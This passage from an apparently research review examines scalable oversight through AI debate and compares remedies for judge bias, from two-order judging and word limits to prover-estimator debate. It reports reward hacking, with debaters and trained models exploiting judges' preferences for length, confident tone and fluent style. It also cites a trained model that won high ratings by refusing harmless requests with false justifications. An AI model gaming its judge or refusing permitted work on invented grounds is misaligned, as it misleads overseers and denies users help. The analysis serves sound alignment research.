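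Writing poses a similar problem. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a judge to compare pieces of creative writing, then trains a writing model against it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf judges of research writing undervalued expert human work relative to fluent prose by models, and warns that such a reward would teach a model to write worse.

Two systems come closer to debate but don't train the debaters' weights. In *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, Bailey (2025) had agents discuss carbon-market policy and revise their own instructions between rounds. GPT-4.1 preferred the agents that could do this, and blind human judgments on a fifth of the comparisons matched its verdicts 80% of the time. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) built a system that argues full policy debates with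 rebuttals. A model judge gave it 17 wins in 20 debates against human-written cases. Five debate coaches also rated its arguments above human ones, though they compared only three of each at a time.

In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on full debates about open questions. Two models took opposite sides of a motion and argued over several rounds. The researchers used an automated score to choose which responses the model should prefer, then trained on these preferences with DPO. Language models supplied most of the score, which covered emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement, relevance, factual accuracy and logical validity. The researchers used 610 motions for training and kept another 100 for testing.

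People also rated the debates on the same six qualities. Their ratings rose for all four trained models, which is better evidence than a rise in the automated score alone. But for factual accuracy, the human and automated ratings diverge in half the cases.

| Model | Automated score, before and after | Human rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.467 → 0.727 | 0.446 → 0.730 |
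| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.621 → 0.786 | 0.617 → 0.782 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.621 → 0.813 | 0.644 → 0.696 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.706 → 0.820 | 0.797 → 0.813 |

Phi and DeepSeek made large gains in accuracy on the automated score, but human raters saw little improvement. The models could have learned to exploit the fact-checking part of the score, or the human ratings could be noisy. The trained models could also search the web and had first learned from debates written by GPT-4o, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of training on the judge's preferences.

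Human ratings are a limited safeguard here because emotional appeal counted toward them, as it did toward the automated score. A debater that became more moving without making a better case would have improved on both measures. The main text of *InspireDebate* reports no test of whether order, length or a confident tone affected the automated score.

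## Which remedies reduce exploitation, and what do they leave open?

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues corrected their reward for the effects of order and length, but their model still learned a more decisive tone. Most remedies are similarly limited because they deal with one bias while training continues to reward whatever else sways the judge.

Researchers have tried few of these remedies during training. Most of the evidence comes from static tests, in which nobody has optimised the speeches against the remedy. Such tests can mislead, because a judge's error rates can change once training begins, as they did in Zhou's experiment.

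### Judging in both orders

To counter position bias, the judge can read each pair of speeches twice, in opposite orders, with a flipped verdict counting as a tie. Xu and colleagues' formula for pairwise comparisons shows how well this should work. Let d stand for everything that favours speech a over speech b apart from position, and κ for the judge's bias towards the speech it reads first. The total inside the formula's brackets is d + κ when a comes first and d − κ when it comes second. If the two readings are independent, then

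$$\frac{\Pr(a \text{ wins both})}{\Pr(b \text{ wins both})} = e^{d+\kappa} \times e^{d-\kappa} = e^{2d}$$

The position bias cancels, so it doesn't affect which speech tends to win the decided pairs, but it reduces the number of pairs the judge decides. If d is 0.4, a judge with no position bias leaves 48% of pairs undecided, while a judge with a κ of 1.36, Xu and colleagues' estimate for Claude Opus 4.8, leaves 66% undecided. The favoured speech wins 69% of the decided pairs in both cases, but the biased judge leaves fewer decided pairs to train on. Each comparison also takes two calls to the judge instead of one.

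Any credit the judge gives for length, tone or a familiar style is part of d, so reading the speeches in both orders does not remove it.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used this method throughout training, without an answer key. They did no training run without the method, so we can't tell how much exploitation it prevented. Ties may also weaken the training signal. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary debates, the results were no better than training without a critic. But this is only weak evidence, because a judge can declare a draw for reasons unrelated to order.

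The method also requires speeches that make sense in either order, so it doesn't work for a solution followed by a critique.

### Limiting length

Word limits have the best evidence under training pressure, since without them Kenton and colleagues' critic won on almost every problem. The limits don't require an answer key, and a fixed limit prevents the growth in length that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' relative penalty allowed. But Kenton and colleagues limited only critiques and rebuttals, so they didn't test whether a limit would stop a proposer from padding its solution.

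A length limit can also remove useful content. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, lengthening one side's speeches moved human verdicts towards that side by 11.1 percentage points. This was the largest estimate of the four rhetorical devices tested, although none was statistically significant by itself. The longer speeches also included an additional supporting reason, so part of the shift may have been a fair response to a fuller case.

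This trade-off is probably worse on open questions. A critic can often point out a mathematical error in a sentence or two, but a debater may need a paragraph to explain why an objection to a moral argument fails.

### Rewriting both sides in one style

A third model could, without an answer key, rewrite both speeches in the same plain style before the judge reads them. The reward would depend on the rewritten speeches, while training would still update the debater on its original ones. An emphatic speech and a plain version of it would then earn about the same reward, so training would no longer favour emphasis. Rewriting might also hide wording that the judge prefers because it resembles the judge's own.

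No published debate-training experiment seems to have tried this. The nearest evidence again comes from the study of human judges, where adding jargon to one side's speeches moved verdicts by 7.2 points. A rewriter could replace jargon with ordinary words. It would have more trouble with logical fallacies (7.1 points), which are part of the argument, and with anchoring (9.2 points), which depended on where information appeared. A faithful rewriter would also have to keep a debater's claim that all experts agree.

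Training could also lead the debater to exploit the rewriter. For example, if the rewriter sometimes drops a qualification that weakens a case, training would favour speeches that cause it to drop one. Rewriting also requires at least one extra model call for each speech.

Developers could test the idea with little compute by using best-of-N, which Arcadia Alignment uses as a stand-in for debate training. They would select the speeches the judge most approves of, once from the original texts and once from the rewritten ones, then compare the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers.

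### Training the judge

A developer can fine-tune the judge on examples of known tricks, each paired with the correct verdict. An exposure audit like the one in Lyu and colleagues' experiment could help identify which tricks to include. But a judge trained on one set of texts may do worse on a different set.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using difficult mathematics problems. They trained three judge models, each with three training methods, to choose between a right and a wrong response written by the same model. The training responses came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The researchers then tested the judges on responses from mostly newer models that solved 42% to 50%, using an accuracy measure that accounts for order effects.

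All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training the judges on those responses instead raised their accuracy in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The judges also did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen in training.

Nobody had optimised the responses in this experiment against the judges. Debate training would be a harder test, because the debater keeps learning to produce speeches that the judge overrates. The developer would probably have to update the judge repeatedly, and each update would require new examples with trustworthy verdicts.

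An answer key can supply these verdicts for mathematics. A developer could use human verdicts for open questions, as Arnesen and colleagues did, but their consultants still learned to persuade the judge without making it more accurate.

Examples that differ only in tone are easier to label. If two speeches make the same argument, one firmly and the other plainly, the right verdict is a tie, whatever the correct answer to the question. A developer could therefore train a judge to ignore tone without knowing the correct answers, provided the two speeches make the same argument.

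Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than updating the judge during training, because debate gives the judge a critic that improves along with the proposer. They did not compare the two approaches.

### Letting the judge reason longer

Kenton and colleagues' runs with a weakened judge suggest that judges resist simple tricks better when they reason before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues also found that their reference judge rated models more highly when the judges used to train them reasoned at greater length. Giving non-reasoning judges written grading criteria did not have the same effect.

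However, those high ratings came from refusals with false justifications. Longer reasoning had made the simple tricks less successful, but training produced a more elaborate one.

That experiment had no critic to point out that the model had refused a harmless request. A reasoning judge might do better with an opponent's help, and Kenton and colleagues' main debate runs are consistent with this. But they never trained the same debaters against a judge that reasoned more than usual, so the benefit of additional reasoning in debate is unknown.

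Reasoning judges also take a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used 32 processors to train the model and another 32 to run the judge, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. A reasoning judge can give verdicts without an answer key, but a developer still needs another way to tell whether the trained model's responses have improved.

### Making the judge check the critic's claims

A critic can help a weak judge only if the judge uses the critique well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when this happens, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic built from the same model decided whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

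They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer chose and defended its own answer without a critic. Their main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. A judge that accepts every solution when 60.8% are right gets 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

The researchers also read a sample of correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself. The table lists this as "checking".

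| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

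Debate helped in the top three pairings, where the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was when it read only the solution. The judge also checked the critic's objections, such as a claim that a particular input would make a program fail. In the other two pairings, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections without testing them.

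In the three successful pairings, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while it rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing false positives is more useful for training than reducing false negatives, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer rewards the proposer for giving it. Adding rebuttals made almost no difference; in those three pairings, the judge's verdict stayed the same 94% to 99% of the time.

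With a simpler judging prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points, mainly because consultancy did better. Five pairings are too few to separate the critic's advantage from the judge's checking, or either from general differences in ability between the models.

A later version of the results, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics and reported gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. One was gpt-oss on mathematics, where macro-F1 rose from 0.682 in consultancy to 0.746 in debate. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it read only the solution, so in this case debate may only have avoided the harm caused by the consultant's arguments.

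The judges also relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, so this gap doesn't prove that the critic misled the judge. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges often accepted the critic's opinion without checking the solution, despite instructions to check it. The checking rates in the table don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts.

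That reliance would be dangerous in training. The critics in these tests could agree with a correct solution and earned no reward for getting it rejected. One commenter objected that, without an adversarial debate, the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Under the usual debate reward, a critic learns to attack correct solutions too, and a judge that had benefited from trusting the critic could become easy to exploit.

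Elasky and colleagues propose rewarding debaters only when they disagree and penalising both when they agree on a wrong answer, but they have not trained debaters this way. The penalty also requires a person or the judge to recognise that the agreed answer is wrong.

A judge doesn't need an answer key to check a claim, but it can't check every claim. In the nurse's dilemma, it might be able to check a quotation from the hospital's rules, but not a claim about how much loyalty should count. Developers would still need an answer key for a set of similar questions to find out whether the critic is more accurate than the judge.

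### Using people as judges

Returning to human judges would remove biases specific to language models. Carro and colleagues (2026) compared human and language-model judges using 100 questions about 10 little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers in three short speeches each. The copies wrote each round's speeches at the same time, and the researchers prepared every debate in both orders.

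The study included 507 people across five conditions. In the basic debate condition, each person answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while accuracy among people who questioned a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

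Model judges gave mixed results when the researchers let them rely on their own knowledge.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People gained the most, but all the models except Gemma were still far more accurate than people after the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models already knew many of the facts and so had less to learn. The table gives some evidence that a debate format that helps people may not help a model, but little evidence that people would be better judges on these questions.

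The researchers also instructed models to start with either an accurate or a mistaken belief about the topic, which lowered their initial accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but had little effect on the other three commercial models. This comparison is fairer, but some of the differences between models may come from how each one interpreted the instructions, which told it to speak from the assigned belief and also to revise that belief if it read strong reasons.

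People were more often right when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of their verdicts after reading a debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of the verdicts they gave with at least 85% confidence. A developer could use only these confident verdicts as rewards, but that would discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts. Training might also teach debaters to make people overconfident.

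Neither debaters nor judges were trained in this study, so it provides no evidence about whether people are harder to exploit than models. The earlier figures for jargon and length suggest that people are also sensitive to rhetoric.

Cost alone would prevent people from judging every debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, participants earned a base payment of $4.50 for reading and judging one debate. The longest runs in Liu and colleagues' experiment needed at least 1.2 million verdicts, which would cost more than $5 million at that rate. People could more realistically check a sample of the model judge's verdicts, including verdicts on open questions.

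### Simultaneous final statements

Some remedies change the rules of the debate instead. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time to prevent the late reversals their critic learned, but they have only proposed this.

The change would stop the critic from tailoring its last speech to the proposer's, but the proposer still could not answer an objection that first appears in the critic's final statement. Fixing this would also require a rule against new objections at the end. The detective debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* had a similar rule telling debaters not to introduce new evidence in their rebuttals, but the researchers did not test its effect.

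Even when debaters write their statements simultaneously, the judge has to read one first, which leaves some position bias. Elasky and colleagues had debaters write their rebuttals simultaneously but always showed the judge the critic's second. To remove that bias, the judge would have to read the final statements in both orders.

Arnesen and colleagues used simultaneous speeches to train debaters who were assigned a side, so the format is practical for training. But their experiment did not test the effect of speaking order, and it had no critic whose reward depended on rejecting a solution. Simultaneous speeches need no answer key and should be as easy to use on moral dilemmas as on mathematics.

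### Penalties for spurious critiques

Wells and colleagues also propose penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, but they have not tested this either. Without an answer key, the judge would have to decide whether the proposer has shown this, and a judge that can be fooled by false criticism may be unreliable here too.

Suppose the critic scores 1 if the judge rejects a solution and 0 if the judge accepts it, and loses c if the judge rules the critique spurious. Conceding scores 0. Suppose also that when the critic falsely criticizes a correct solution, the judge rejects the solution 30% of the time and rules the critique spurious 50% of the time. The false critique then scores 0.3 − 0.5c on average, so conceding is better if c is above 0.6.

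Suppose another solution contains a subtle error. An honest critique gets the solution rejected only 20% of the time, and the judge wrongly calls the critique spurious 40% of the time. The critique's expected reward is 0.2 − 0.4c, so any penalty c above 0.5 would discourage it. A penalty large enough to stop the false attack would therefore also stop the honest critique. A more reliable judge would make it easier to set a penalty that deters only false attacks.

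The proposer would also gain from calling every critique spurious, so training could produce a new kind of false accusation. Wells and colleagues worry more generally that when failures are fixed one at a time, subtler ones may appear after each fix.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses arguments that are too complicated for an honest opponent to refute. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and nobody can find the faulty step in a reasonable time. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show why.

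In prover-estimator debate, a prover model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator model gives a probability for each. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim, which the prover can break down further, until it reaches a claim the judge can check.

The estimator doesn't have to find the faulty step. If it gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being correct and their errors are independent, the probability that all the steps are correct is only about 37%. To win, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, and it may not know where the fault is either.

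The evidence for this protocol is theoretical. Its guarantee depends on a stability assumption, that small changes in the estimates don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. The guarantee also depends on the judge being right about the small claims at the end, so the protocol doesn't directly address biases about order, length, tone or style. The protocol needs no answer key for the original question, but a moral disagreement may still come down to a choice between values that the judge can't check.

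### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Bias or problem | Evidence | Usable on open questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, with flips as ties | Position | One training experiment, with no comparison run | Yes, if the speeches can change places |
| Word limits | Length | Training on mathematics | Yes, but they may cut useful reasons |
| Neutral rewriting | Tone and style | No direct test | Yes, but it may alter the argument |
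| Training the judge | Known tricks | Mainly static tests | Yes, with human verdicts or pairs that differ only in tone |
| Longer reasoning | Simple tricks | Training, but new tricks fooled stronger judges | Yes, but success is hard to confirm |
| Checking the critic's claims | Unsupported claims | Static tests, with gains in three of five pairings | Only for claims that the judge can check |
| Human judges | Biases specific to models | Static tests with mixed results | Yes, for samples |
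| Simultaneous final statements | The advantage of the last word | Only proposed for proposer and critic | Yes |
| Penalties for spurious critiques | False criticism | Only proposed | Only if the judge can recognise false criticism |
| Prover-estimator debate | Arguments too complex to refute | Theory only | Only if the dispute reduces to checkable claims |
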